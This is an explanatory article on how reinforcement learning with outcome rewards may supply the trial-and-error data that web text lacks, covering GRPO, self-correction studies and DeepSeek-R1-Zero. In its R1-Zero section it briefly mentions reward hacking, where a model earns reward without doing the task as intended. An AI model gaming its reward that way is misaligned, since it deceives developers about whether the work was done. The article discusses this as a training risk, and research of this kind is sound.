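# Reinforcement learning as a source of the trial-and-error data that web text lacks

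## What does web text leave out, and what is reinforcement learning meant to add?

A large language model is a program that continues text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, mostly from the web. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the kind of output that scored well more likely. Since 2024 developers have relied on reinforcement learning to build models that reason at length and models that write software. One argument for it is that the web corpus contains little of the process behind finished work, because people seldom publish how they got there.

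In an invented but ordinary example, the fix for a bug appears on the web as a pull request, a proposed change to a shared code base that anyone can read on a site such as GitHub. It is titled "Daily report drops orders on clock-change days" and links to a complaint from a shop owner whose report for the last Sunday in October is missing its late-evening orders. The programmer explains in two sentences that the code treated every day as 24 hours long and now looks up the next local midnight instead. The fix changes five lines in one file. A reviewer has written "nice catch" and merged it.

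The developer's afternoon went differently from what those five lines suggest. She ran the report for the same Sunday and it came out complete, because her laptop was set to Greenwich time and the shop's server to Berlin time. When she changed her laptop's setting to match, the orders disappeared. She first suspected that a "less than" in the comparison at the end of the day might need to be "less than or equal to". She changed it, but the orders were still missing, and a test that used to pass now failed because an order placed at exactly midnight counted on two days. She undid the change. Then she printed the start and end of the day as the program computed them and saw that the day ended at 11 p.m. The clocks had gone back that night, so the day had 25 hours, but the code had added 24 to midnight. Once she knew this, she wrote the fix in ten minutes.

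The pull request is finished-product text because it shows the result of the work without the steps that led to it. A record of those steps, including the wrong guess, the failed test and the revert, would be process data.

An afternoon is long for a fix of this size, but the pattern is realistic. In *Edit-Run Behavior in Programming and Debugging*, Alaboudi (2021) analysed 28 hours of work by 11 professional developers, who edited and ran their program seven times on average before fixing a defect. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports that the average fix in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of 500 real GitHub issues and their fixes, changes only 14.3 lines in 1.25 files. Annotators thought 91% of those issues would take under an hour, according to figures in *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024). They may have been optimistic. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports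 that people new to the code needed about 33 minutes on average for issues marked as under 15 minutes, though they tried only four. Smaller fixes tend to be quicker, but a small, precise edit can take a while if finding the right place requires a lot of context, as the annotators for *SWE-bench Multimodal* noticed, and the changed lines show none of that searching.

### Why copying finished work may not be enough

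Pretraining is a form of imitation. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training then adjusts the model to give the actual next token a higher probability. After trillions of tokens, it is a base model that can continue a bug report or a proof the way people who write them would.

Acting for many steps in a row is harder, because each step builds on the model's own earlier output. Researchers who trained robots and game players by imitation had met this problem long before. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) considered a learner that copies an expert and errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. Over T steps, the learner can make on the order of T²ε mistakes in the worst case, compared with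 about Tε if its error rate stayed at ε. The number can grow this fast because a mistake at any step may put the learner in a situation the expert never met, where its training gives no guidance and it can keep erring for all the remaining steps. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the worst case is about ten mistakes rather than 0.1.

One test used a kart-racing video game. Recordings of a good driver rarely show the kart on the grass, so a learner trained on them has little information about what to do once it leaves the track. The researchers therefore let the learner drive, asked the expert for the right action in every situation it reached, and retrained it on the old and new data together. If the learner can recover from mistakes within a few steps, the expected damage then grows only in proportion to T, the number of steps in the task.

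If a model's training text contained only merged fixes, it would include no examples of a programmer breaking the code, such as by changing "less than" to "less than or equal to", and then reverting the change. A model that made the same mistake would be in a situation it hadn't seen in training. Under the T²ε bound, the total error from imitation can grow with the square of the number of steps, but this is a worst case, and errors may compound less in real tasks.

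There is some direct evidence that language models make more errors when their earlier output contains errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number attached to each. On every turn, the model had to look up the number for a given word and add it to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even though a turn counted as correct if the model added properly to the previous total, whether or not that total was right. Larger models were no less affected. The researchers guess that because models are trained on likely continuations, they continue a history full of errors with more errors. "Thinking" models, which write out working before they answer, were not affected, but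 the comparison does not show whether this is due to their training or the extra working.

Recovering from mistakes matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently, and can never repair a mistake. Sinha and colleagues show that it has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. The formula doesn't apply to a model that can detect and undo its mistakes.

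### Who described the gap

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, an early paper on this problem in language models, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) wrote that most training data "only reflects the outcome of a decision making process, not the process itself", and that models therefore never learn to search, plan or backtrack (recognise that an approach has failed and return to try another). To support this, they trained small models on written-out searches that included dead ends.

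Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, made the same point about mathematics, using a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line turns about one point of a finite set until it touches another point, which becomes the new pivot, and so on forever. Contestants had to show that the starting point and line can be chosen so that every point serves as pivot infinitely often. The solution fits in a few sentences and uses no advanced theory, yet only a handful of the 600-odd contestants found it. Most tried standard tools that failed, such as the convex hull (the outline of the outermost points). The solution is easy to find online, but discussion of why the standard tools fail is not. In the notation of Xiang and colleagues, a question q leads first to thoughts z₁, …, z_K, which textbooks omit, and then to the solution steps s₁, …, sₙ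 and the answer a.

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, called web text "the compressed final outcome of a verbose human thought process". They wanted models to learn more from each page because computing power for pretraining was growing faster than the supply of human writing. So they had a language model write the missing thoughts back into web documents and trained on the result, without any reinforcement learning. The added thoughts were tidy, mostly background knowledge and step-by-step derivations. For the clock-change bug, a reconstruction in that style would explain why a day can have 25 hours but would probably leave out the wrong guess about midnight. Reconstructing the reasoning that supports a result does not recover the failed attempts that came before it, though both can be called "process".

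Developers of coding models have mostly focused on the missing trial and error. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) explains that a pull request shows which files changed, but not how the developer found them, what they read before editing or how test results shaped later revisions. Some developers have added mistakes by hand. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) used simulated work sessions in which the model opens the wrong file, with inserted lines such as "I realize that I do not need to modify this file". *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, by Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026), still gave the gap as a reason for adding records of AI agents at work to the training text, because natural software data lacked examples of testing changes and recovering from failures. All of these researchers proposed a remedy, so their agreement shows that the diagnosis is popular among people who build models,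 but experiments are needed to determine how much harm the gap does.

### What reinforcement learning is meant to supply

Reinforcement learning can produce the missing record of trial and error another way, by having the model fix the code itself. Developers build an environment by packaging the shop's code from before the fix with the complaint, a command line and a set of tests. The model works there as a coding agent, running commands and responding to the results. *daVinci-Dev* describes the typical cycle as finding the relevant files, reading them, editing, testing and revising. One complete try is an attempt (a "rollout" in most papers), and the text and actions the model produces during it are the trace.

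When the attempt ends, a program runs the tests and gives a score, such as 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. This score is an outcome reward because it depends only on the final result, and a verifiable reward because a program computes it. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, distinguishes training with verifiable rewards from two other kinds of training that commonly follow pretraining: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates selected examples, and preference tuning, in which the model is scored by a second model trained to predict what people like.

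The score depends only on the final result, so an attempt that includes a wrong guess, a failed test and a revert before reaching a working fix scores as high as one that goes straight to the answer. An attempt that sticks with the wrong guess scores zero. Training therefore rewards recovery, even though nobody has written an example of it for the model to copy. The traces also start from the model's own errors, a part of Ross and colleagues' remedy that pretraining lacks. Their learner, however, had an expert to supply the right move. A model under an outcome reward has to find a successful course by itself before training can reinforce anything, so the outcome depends heavily on what the base model can already do.

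The idea predates the models that made it famous. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write out reasoning for questions with known answers, kept the reasoning that reached the right answer, trained the model to imitate it and repeated the cycle. Practitioners now call the core of this method rejection fine-tuning. It gave no training signal on problems that the model failed, so the researchers supplied the correct answer as a hint and had the model produce reasoning that led to it. When OpenAI released a preview of its model o1 in September 2024, *Learning to reason with LLMs* credited large-scale reinforcement learning with teaching the model to correct its mistakes and to "try a different approach when the current one isn't working", but did not explain the training method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in *DeepSeek-R1*. The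 paper describes a model, R1-Zero, that started from a base model and received rewards only for correct final answers and the required format. It had no human-written reasoning to imitate, but its traces still came to include checking and trying alternatives. Over the next two years developers extended the approach from exam questions to software. In January 2026 *daVinci-Dev* described the dominant way to build coding agents as fine-tuning on selected traces, followed by reinforcement learning on the results of running code. In October, Singhal and colleagues named four coding models, among them Qwen3-Coder-Next and GLM-5, whose developers had also added a mid-training stage after general pretraining, with hundreds of billions of tokens chosen to prepare the model for agent work.

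### Four claims in one

The idea that reinforcement learning makes up for what web text lacks combines four claims, and each could be true even if the next is false.

1. Rewards on outcomes produce trial and error. A trace has to contain wrong turns that the model detects and abandons, and abandoning them has to help it reach the answer. Phrases that merely sound like second thoughts would not count.
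2. The result is more than a replay of the base model. The web does hold some commit histories and review discussions, and a reward might only make habits learned from them more frequent. Comparing the trained model with many attempts by its own base model is one way to find out.
3. The training lengthened the tasks that AI can finish. The usual measure is the time horizon, the human completion time of tasks at which a model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. A rising time horizon could also come from larger models, better pretraining text or more computing power per task.
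4. It reaches work whose success is hard to check. The clock-change bug came with tests that a program could run in seconds. A legal brief has no such tests, and whether a company chose the right product to build may not be clear for years.

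## How much trial and error does web text contain, and does the gap matter?

All four claims assume that web text holds little process data. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) checked this for mathematics in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They drew 200,000 random documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of web pages selected for their mathematical content. They then had a language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, count how often the writer of each document backtracked, verified a result, set a subgoal (such as isolating x in one equation before substituting it into another) or worked backwards from the desired answer. From the average counts per document, they concluded that backtracking and verification "appear infrequently" even in this text.

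A low average per document is hard to interpret, because many of the pages don't solve anything. *open web math raw 900001 933334*, a dataset posted by the user Asap7772 on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, contains OpenWebMath pages with labels of the same kind. According to the labels, six of the 16 pages in the preview contain no problem, including a list of a mathematician's publications and the documentation for a piece of web software. Only one page, a question on the forum Math StackExchange, has the label for backtracking. Sixteen pages are far too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that the average reflects both people's tendency to leave out their wrong turns and the number of pages that have no reason to include any.

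### Process data that the web does hold

In the StackExchange thread, a student trying to graph y = x²/(x² + 3) has worked out a messy second derivative and can't factor it. Another user suggests not expanding the expression. This is real trial and error, but the student got stuck and the solution came from someone else.

Other places on the web also preserve parts of the process, and each leaves something out.

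| Source | What it records | What it usually omits |
|---|---|---|
| Forum threads | A failed attempt and other people's answers | How the person answering found the cause |
| Issue trackers | Symptoms, steps to reproduce them, early guesses | What the developer read and ran between comments |
| Mailing lists | Successive versions of a patch and the arguments about them | Versions the author dropped before posting |
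| Commit histories | Saved versions of the code in order, including some reverts | Failed runs and edits the author undid before saving |
| Code review | A reviewer's objection and the author's revision | How the reviewer noticed the problem |

People write these records when they have something to show or ask. In the clock-change example, the wrong guess about midnight lasted a few minutes, and the developer undid it before saving anything to the shared history. It would appear in none of the five unless she chose to mention it. The histories are still useful enough that developers have trained coding agents on them, but they probably contain many more cases of one person correcting another than of writers catching their own mistakes halfway through.

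### A test with a number game

The scarcity of trial and error would matter little if models learned to solve problems just as well from clean solutions. In *Stream of Search*, Gandhi and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a game in which the player adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides a few given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. With 74, 24, 36 and 44 and a target of 18, one solution is 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18.

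Finding a solution usually takes some search. A player might begin with 74 − 44 = 30, which leaves 24, 36 and 30. Adding 24 and 36 gives 60, but no operation on 60 and 30 gives 18. The player has to go back to 24, 36 and 30 and try 36 − 24 = 12, and then 30 − 12 = 18. With four numbers, there are six possible pairs at the first step, three at the second and one at the third, with four operations to choose from each time. That makes 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 possible paths.

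The researchers generated 500,000 problems and prepared two kinds of training text. The clean version gave only the steps of a correct solution. The search version was the full record of a simple search program, including dead ends and returns to earlier positions. They used 12 such programs, none of them very good. They trained two small language models from scratch for the same number of steps, one on each kind of text. On new sets of numbers, the model trained on clean solutions solved 25.73% of problems and the model trained on search records solved 51.27%, even though only 57% of those records reached a solution.

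The search-trained model improved further when the researchers rewarded it for correct answers. Three rounds of training on its own successful attempts raised its accuracy by about 5 percentage points, and a reinforcement learning method that also favoured short answers raised it by about 6. The improved models solved roughly 36% of the training problems on which the search programs had failed when the researchers built the data, and about 4% of harder problems that none of the 12 programs could solve.

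The original comparison gave the search-trained model one advantage, because its answer could run to thousands of tokens and counted as correct if a solution appeared anywhere in it, while the other model wrote three steps and stopped. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) therefore gave both kinds of model equal computing power at test time. A model trained on clean solutions could use it for many independent tries, and a problem counted as solved if any of them was right. Training on clean solutions then gave better results in Countdown, while training on search records gave better results in Sudoku.

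In Countdown, the search-trained model was inefficient in the same way as the program it copied. It tended to make many mistakes on problems where the program had made many, whereas the model trained on clean solutions solved most problems in fewer than ten tries. When Qin and colleagues cut one intermediate step from the search records, a model trained on the shorter version did about as well as the one trained on clean solutions. Going back may have helped in Sudoku because the boards had about 60 empty cells, so a fresh try has to get a long series of guesses right at once. Repeated tries also help only if someone can tell which one is right, which is trivial in both games but not in most work.

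Reinforcement learning then improved the search-trained models at every computing budget, and they found effective strategies absent from their training records. It also made the models trained on clean solutions more accurate on a single try, but they gained less from repeated tries than before. In these games, examples of failed search were most valuable as preparation for reinforcement learning. Later Countdown experiments with ready-made Qwen and Llama models suggest the same.

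### Models that miss their own mistakes

The game-playing models were trained only on solutions or searches. A commercial model was trained on many forum answers that point out errors, so it may be able to correct mistakes and still fail to correct its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates the ability to correct errors from the habit of doing so by putting the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In one example, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other version, the model has to continue a reply that already begins with that answer. The model corrects the user but ends its own reply without a correction.

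The tests ranged from trivial questions like this one to school mathematics and harder problems with mistakes that models had really made. Tsui ran them on 14 open models without reasoning training and measured what he called the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own text) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's text)

A model that reached the right answer after 60% of users' errors and 21% of its own would have a blind spot of 65%. The 14 models averaged 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the closed models that could be tested, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

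This does not mean that models overlook two thirds of their mistakes, because a planted error may be one that the model would never have made. When Tsui took errors that models had made and not corrected, and put them in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models could have corrected those errors the first time but didn't, and they may not have known enough to correct the rest.

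Stronger models may have more errors of that kind. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and a version of Claude, fixed their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. It proposes that this is because a stronger model's errors are deeper. This is plausible, since a stronger model makes fewer of the mistakes that are easy to fix.

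Adding the word "Wait" after a planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. With its thinking mode switched off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer in 11.7% of cases. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% it reached with thinking switched on. The models could evidently correct these errors but didn't start doing so without the added word. However, every reply in the test contained an error, so it was always right to reconsider, whereas in ordinary use a model also has to recognize when a reply needs reconsidering.

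To learn why the models rarely started on their own, Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in supervised fine-tuning data sets. In five sets of ordinary instructions and answers, the median example contained none of these words, and 95% of examples contained at most one. In two large sets of traces from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. These traces are much longer, which explains part of the difference, and "However" does not always introduce a correction.

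Firmer evidence comes from a training experiment in which Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces. The model's blind spot fell by 76.0%, and on the school mathematics problems it fell from 97% to 35%. More than 98% of the traces were about other subjects, so the model probably learned a general habit of reconsidering rather than more mathematics.

These results suggest that part of the problem arises after pretraining. Human demonstrations and preference ratings favour polished answers, and Tsui argues that models learn from them to produce answers without visible corrections. He also suspects that "Wait" works because the model learned during pretraining that a re-examination tends to follow such words. If so, web text may contain enough examples to teach this pattern, although pretraining text can also include reasoning written by other models, which may have contributed.

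In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) offer a mathematical account in which a model overlooks its own error when small disturbances in its internal state grow instead of fading as it writes. Their evidence is weak. Their formula for how strong a cue such as "Wait" must be gives no meaningful threshold in the range where they place the blind spot, and they report an average blind spot of 64.5% for four models whose individual rates average about 36%.

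### Writing the missing steps back in

If web text leaves out the thinking behind it, a model might be able to fill it in. In *Quiet-STaR* (2024), Zelikman, Harik and colleagues had a model generate a short thought after each token of ordinary web text, and training reinforced the thoughts that made the following text easier to predict. Without any training on the test, the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 5.9% to 10.9%. Accuracy was still low, but the experiment showed that plain text could provide a reward for reasoning, without questions and answers.

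Ruan and colleagues reported a larger gain from having a language model write the missing thoughts into web documents. A small model trained on the expanded documents scored 25.4% on a test of competition mathematics, compared with 5.7% for one trained on the same amount of raw text. Some of the gain may come from knowledge that the stronger model added when it wrote the thoughts. But in another experiment, a model with about a billion parameters wrote the thoughts for its own training, and it kept improving over three rounds of writing and retraining.

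Li, Li and colleagues (2025) at Tencent applied reinforcement learning to the problem on a larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*. They cut web text into sentences and had the model reason before it predicted the next sentence or one missing from the middle. A second model compared the prediction with the real text and gave a reward of 1 if the meaning matched and 0 if it did not. The method needs no known answers or tests beyond the text itself, but the reward is only as reliable as the second model's judgement. The model first needed some supervised fine-tuning to follow the instruction to predict a sentence.

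The base model Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 20.6% after the fine-tuning to 27.2%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems took the same model to 27.6%, and using the two methods in sequence took it to 29.9%. There were also gains outside mathematics, including 8.1 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions. But Li and colleagues added selected questions and answers to the web text for the mathematics experiments, so the mathematics gains do not come from web pages alone.

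All three methods reward or select thoughts that fit the finished text, so they don't recover the author's failed attempts. Any mistakes in the reasoning are the model's own, which may be an advantage for training.

The claim that web text lacks trial and error is therefore true in a weaker form than its supporters often state. Examples are scarce per page, but the web is very large. Tsui's 5,306 traces had at most 1,024 tokens each, for a total of at most about 5.4 million. OpenWebMath alone has 14.7 billion tokens, so if a thousandth of it showed people correcting themselves, that would be 14.7 million. A model has probably seen enough to learn what a correction looks like, and a small amount of concentrated training can make it start correcting itself.

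That is less reassuring for long tasks. Noticing a wrong sum in the previous line is much easier than working on a bug for an afternoon, where the sign of a mistake may be a test that fails an hour later in another file. Forum threads and commit histories are worst at recording how the developer reacts to that test, and these experiments did not show that a few thousand short traces could fill that gap.

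## How does a reward for the final answer produce written trial and error?

Training on an outcome reward can make a model revert bad edits more often, even though the reward depends only on the final answer. The training compares several attempts at the same problem, and whatever occurs more often in the successful attempts than in the failed ones becomes more likely in later attempts.

### One round of training

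The best-known way to make this comparison is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the clock-change bug. They differ because the model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it assigns. Two attempts pass the tests and six fail. GRPO turns the reward rᵢ of each attempt into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

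Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

The mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The advantage for a success is larger in magnitude because successes are rarer. If six attempts had passed, a success would get +0.58 and a failure −1.73.

Training then adjusts the model to make attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. In the version that *DeepSeek-R1* gives, it maximises the average over the group of

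min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β·D

Here ρᵢ is the probability of attempt i under the adjusted model, divided by its probability under the model that produced it. The clip function limits how much one update can gain from any attempt. With ε = 0.2, for instance, raising a successful attempt's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement.

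An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), usually relies on a second model to estimate, partway through an attempt, how much reward the attempt will earn. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of the paper, argues that this estimate becomes harder when models reflect and revise, because the end of an attempt may contradict its beginning. GRPO avoids the problem by using only the group's final scores.

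Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if a successful attempt begins with a wrong guess, the update reinforces the guess along with the recovery.

### How the comparison separates a wrong guess from a recovery

Suppose all eight attempts begin by changing "less than" to "less than or equal to". Both successful attempts revert the change and then find the 25-hour day. One failed attempt also reverts it but finds nothing better, and the other five keep it. The advantages of the three attempts that revert it sum to 2 × 1.73 − 0.58 = +2.9. The wrong edit occurs in all eight attempts, whose advantages sum to 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58 = 0. The update therefore makes reverting more likely and has no net effect on the likelihood of the wrong edit.

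Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, derive the general rule. Let n of G attempts succeed, and let some feature occur in k₊ of the successes and k₋ of the failures. Each success has an advantage of √((G − n)/n) and each failure −√(n/(G − n)), so the net push on the feature is

k₊√((G − n)/n) − k₋√(n/(G − n)) = √(n(G − n)) × (k₊/n − k₋/(G − n))

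The last bracket is the share of successes that have the feature minus the share of failures that have it. For the revert, the formula gives √12 × (1 − 1/6) = 2.9. The derivation leaves out clipping, the penalty for moving away from the reference copy, and differences between tokens, so it predicts the direction of the push better than its size.

By this rule, a "wait" that appears as often in wrong answers as in right ones becomes neither more nor less likely, so empty phrases should not spread just because they sound thoughtful. But the comparison does not separate causes of success from things that merely accompany it, and a group of eight attempts will contain many coincidences. These cancel out only when training averages over many groups.

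The rule also implies that the reward reinforces backtracking only while it helps. Once some attempts pass without making the wrong edit, that edit becomes rarer among successes than among failures, so training starts to suppress it. If the model stopped making the edit, the backtracking that reverts it would disappear too.

If all attempts in a group succeed or all fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. This happens often on hard problems. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time fails all eight attempts in 92% of groups. It also happens on easy problems. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulated training on 6,000 problems in groups of eight, and the share of groups with no signal rose towards 100% as the simulated model mastered the problems. A variant called DAPO replaces such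 groups with new samples.

Any additional reward can cause trouble in these groups. *EFRame* (2025) points out that if developers also reward short answers, the training signal in a group where every answer is wrong comes only from differences in length, so training reinforces the shortest wrong answer.

### Learning from successes or from failures

Rejection fine-tuning, as in STaR, trains the model only on its successful attempts. The table compares it with GRPO on the same eight attempts and adds a useless step that occurs in one success and five failures.

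| Feature of the attempt | Successes with it | Failures with it | Net push under GRPO | Share of imitated traces with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes "less than" | 2 of 2 | 6 of 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Reverts the change | 2 of 2 | 1 of 6 | +2.9 | 100% |
| Reinstalls the shop's software packages | 1 of 2 | 5 of 6 | −1.2 | 50% |

Imitation copies the wrong edit along with the revert. If the model normally makes that edit in half of its attempts but happened to make it in all eight, imitating the two successes would make it more common. GRPO would not change how often the model makes it, because the edit appears just as often in the failures.

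Rejection fine-tuning is still a strong method. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that with unlimited attempts and very small updates, it pushes the model in the same direction as reinforcement learning on a reward of 1 or 0. In practice, the methods diverge because each group of attempts is small and the model repeatedly imitates its chance features. In their experiment, in which a small model rewrote strings of symbols, rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but levelled off.

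Failed attempts are useful for training even without successful ones. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained two Qwen models on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem. One version of the training only made correct attempts more probable. Another only made wrong attempts less probable, so the model never trained on a correct answer.

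Training on failures alone often matched or beat GRPO. It raised accuracy on a single try and also pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for k up to 256. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on successes alone raised single-try accuracy but lowered pass@k for k above 8, because the model's attempts had become too similar.

Zhu and colleagues explain this by tracking how training changes the probability of each token. Making a chosen token more probable makes all the alternatives less probable, including those that lead to other correct solutions. When training instead lowers the chosen token's probability, the alternatives gain probability roughly in proportion to how likely they already were. If the model learns not to change the comparison, it becomes more likely to print the start and end of the day, provided it already tended to do so sometimes. A failure shows the model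 one thing to avoid, and the better idea has to come from what it already knows. Both Qwen models knew a lot of mathematics, so the result may not hold for weaker models.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero made outcome rewards famous. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter base model, and used GRPO on problems such as mathematics questions with known answers and programming exercises with test cases. In a short instruction, DeepSeek told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, without telling it to check its work or try alternatives. DeepSeek chose not to use a second trained model to score the attempts, because in large-scale training such scores are prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task as intended.

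DeepSeek did without human-written answers because, according to the *Nature* supplement, they "often omit critical reasoning components such as explicit reflection and verification steps". Others make the same complaint about web text. The training ran for about 198 hours on 512 processors. DeepSeek put the cost at $202,000, excluding the base model.

Accuracy on a single try at the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to the January 2025 preprint. Nature Asia gives a final score of 77.9% for the version in *Nature*, or about two more of the 30 problems. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the preprint's figure to 86.7%. On the MATH test, accuracy on the three easiest of five difficulty levels soon reached 90% to 95%, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90% over the whole run.

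The traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek had three people choose words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake", "however", "retry" and "check". The number of times these words appeared rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after step 8,000.

These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, partly because R1-Zero also writes longer answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 MATH problems to both the base model and R1-Zero. Correct answers averaged 621 characters for the base model and 4,965 for R1-Zero, about eight times as long. If these lengths are comparable with the counts, reflective words became no more frequent per page. The rise of "wait" is harder to explain by length, but at step 8,200, close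 to the spike, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt. The base model also produced some of this reflective wording before any reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek's best-known example is the "aha moment" of an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. The model squares both sides twice and gets an equation containing x⁴. It then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again from the original equation. Treating the equation as a quadratic in a instead of an equation in x would help at this point, because it then factors neatly. DeepSeek printed only part of the trace, which ends as the model squares both sides again, so we can't tell whether starting again helped.

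The preprint described the episode as showing "the power and beauty of reinforcement learning". Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek toned down language describing the model as human-like after peer review.

A better test is whether attempts with reflection are more often right. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected and sampled 100 answers to each. On nearly half of the questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate than those without. Reflective wording is therefore a poor sign of a correct answer. Reflection may still have helped on those questions, since a model may reflect mostly when an attempt is already going badly.

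### Could the scoring method itself make answers longer?

Liu and colleagues also argue that GRPO can lengthen answers independently of any change in reasoning, because the form they analyse divides each attempt's contribution to the objective by its number of tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 then receives a penalty of about 0.0012 per token if it is 500 tokens long, but only 0.00012 if it is 5,000 tokens long. Training therefore favours long answers among the wrong ones, and short answers among the correct ones because they receive a larger reward per token.

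The researchers removed both this division and the division by the standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They then trained a small Qwen model with each method. Answers grew longer under both while the reward was rising. When progress slowed, the answers kept getting longer under ordinary GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers on the test problems were also much shorter under Dr. GRPO. *RL in Name Only* (2025) reports a similar pattern with a simpler training method. Models trained on both right and wrong answers wrote more than models trained only on right ones.

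The bias shortens answers when a model learns from successes and lengthens them when it learns from failures, so it could also distort comparisons between the two. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated such a comparison without the bias and found the same trends.

The bias is real, but it probably explains little of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't divide by length, although it may not match the training code exactly. More importantly, R1-Zero's correct answers became eight times as long, while the bias would have made them shorter. Wrong answers grew by about the same factor, from 1,039 to 8,206 characters. They were about 1.7 times as long as correct ones both before and after training, perhaps because harder questions need more work.

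The choice of training algorithm also affects answer length. According to the *Nature* supplement, PPO usually penalizes the model at every token for moving away from the reference copy, which may discourage long answers. GRPO applies that penalty separately from the reward, so it avoids this effect.

### Traces that read like conversations

Counting words such as "wait" reveals little about how a trace is organised. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared traces from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with traces from ordinary chat models built from the same base models. The traces covered 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects. The researchers used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to identify four features of conversation: a question followed by its answer, a shift to another viewpoint, a conflict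 between viewpoints, and a reconciliation. Its counts agreed reasonably well with those of a human rater.

After adjustment for the problem and trace length, R1's traces were 34.5 percentage points more likely than its chat counterpart's to contain a question and answer, and 21.3 points more likely to contain a shift of viewpoint. The differences were larger for QwQ-32B. On a chemistry problem, R1 followed an analogy with the objection "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene", while the chat model went straight on to a wrong answer. In a sentence-rewriting task, R1 rejected one of its suggestions because it added an idea that the original lacked. Such exchanges were more common on harder problems.

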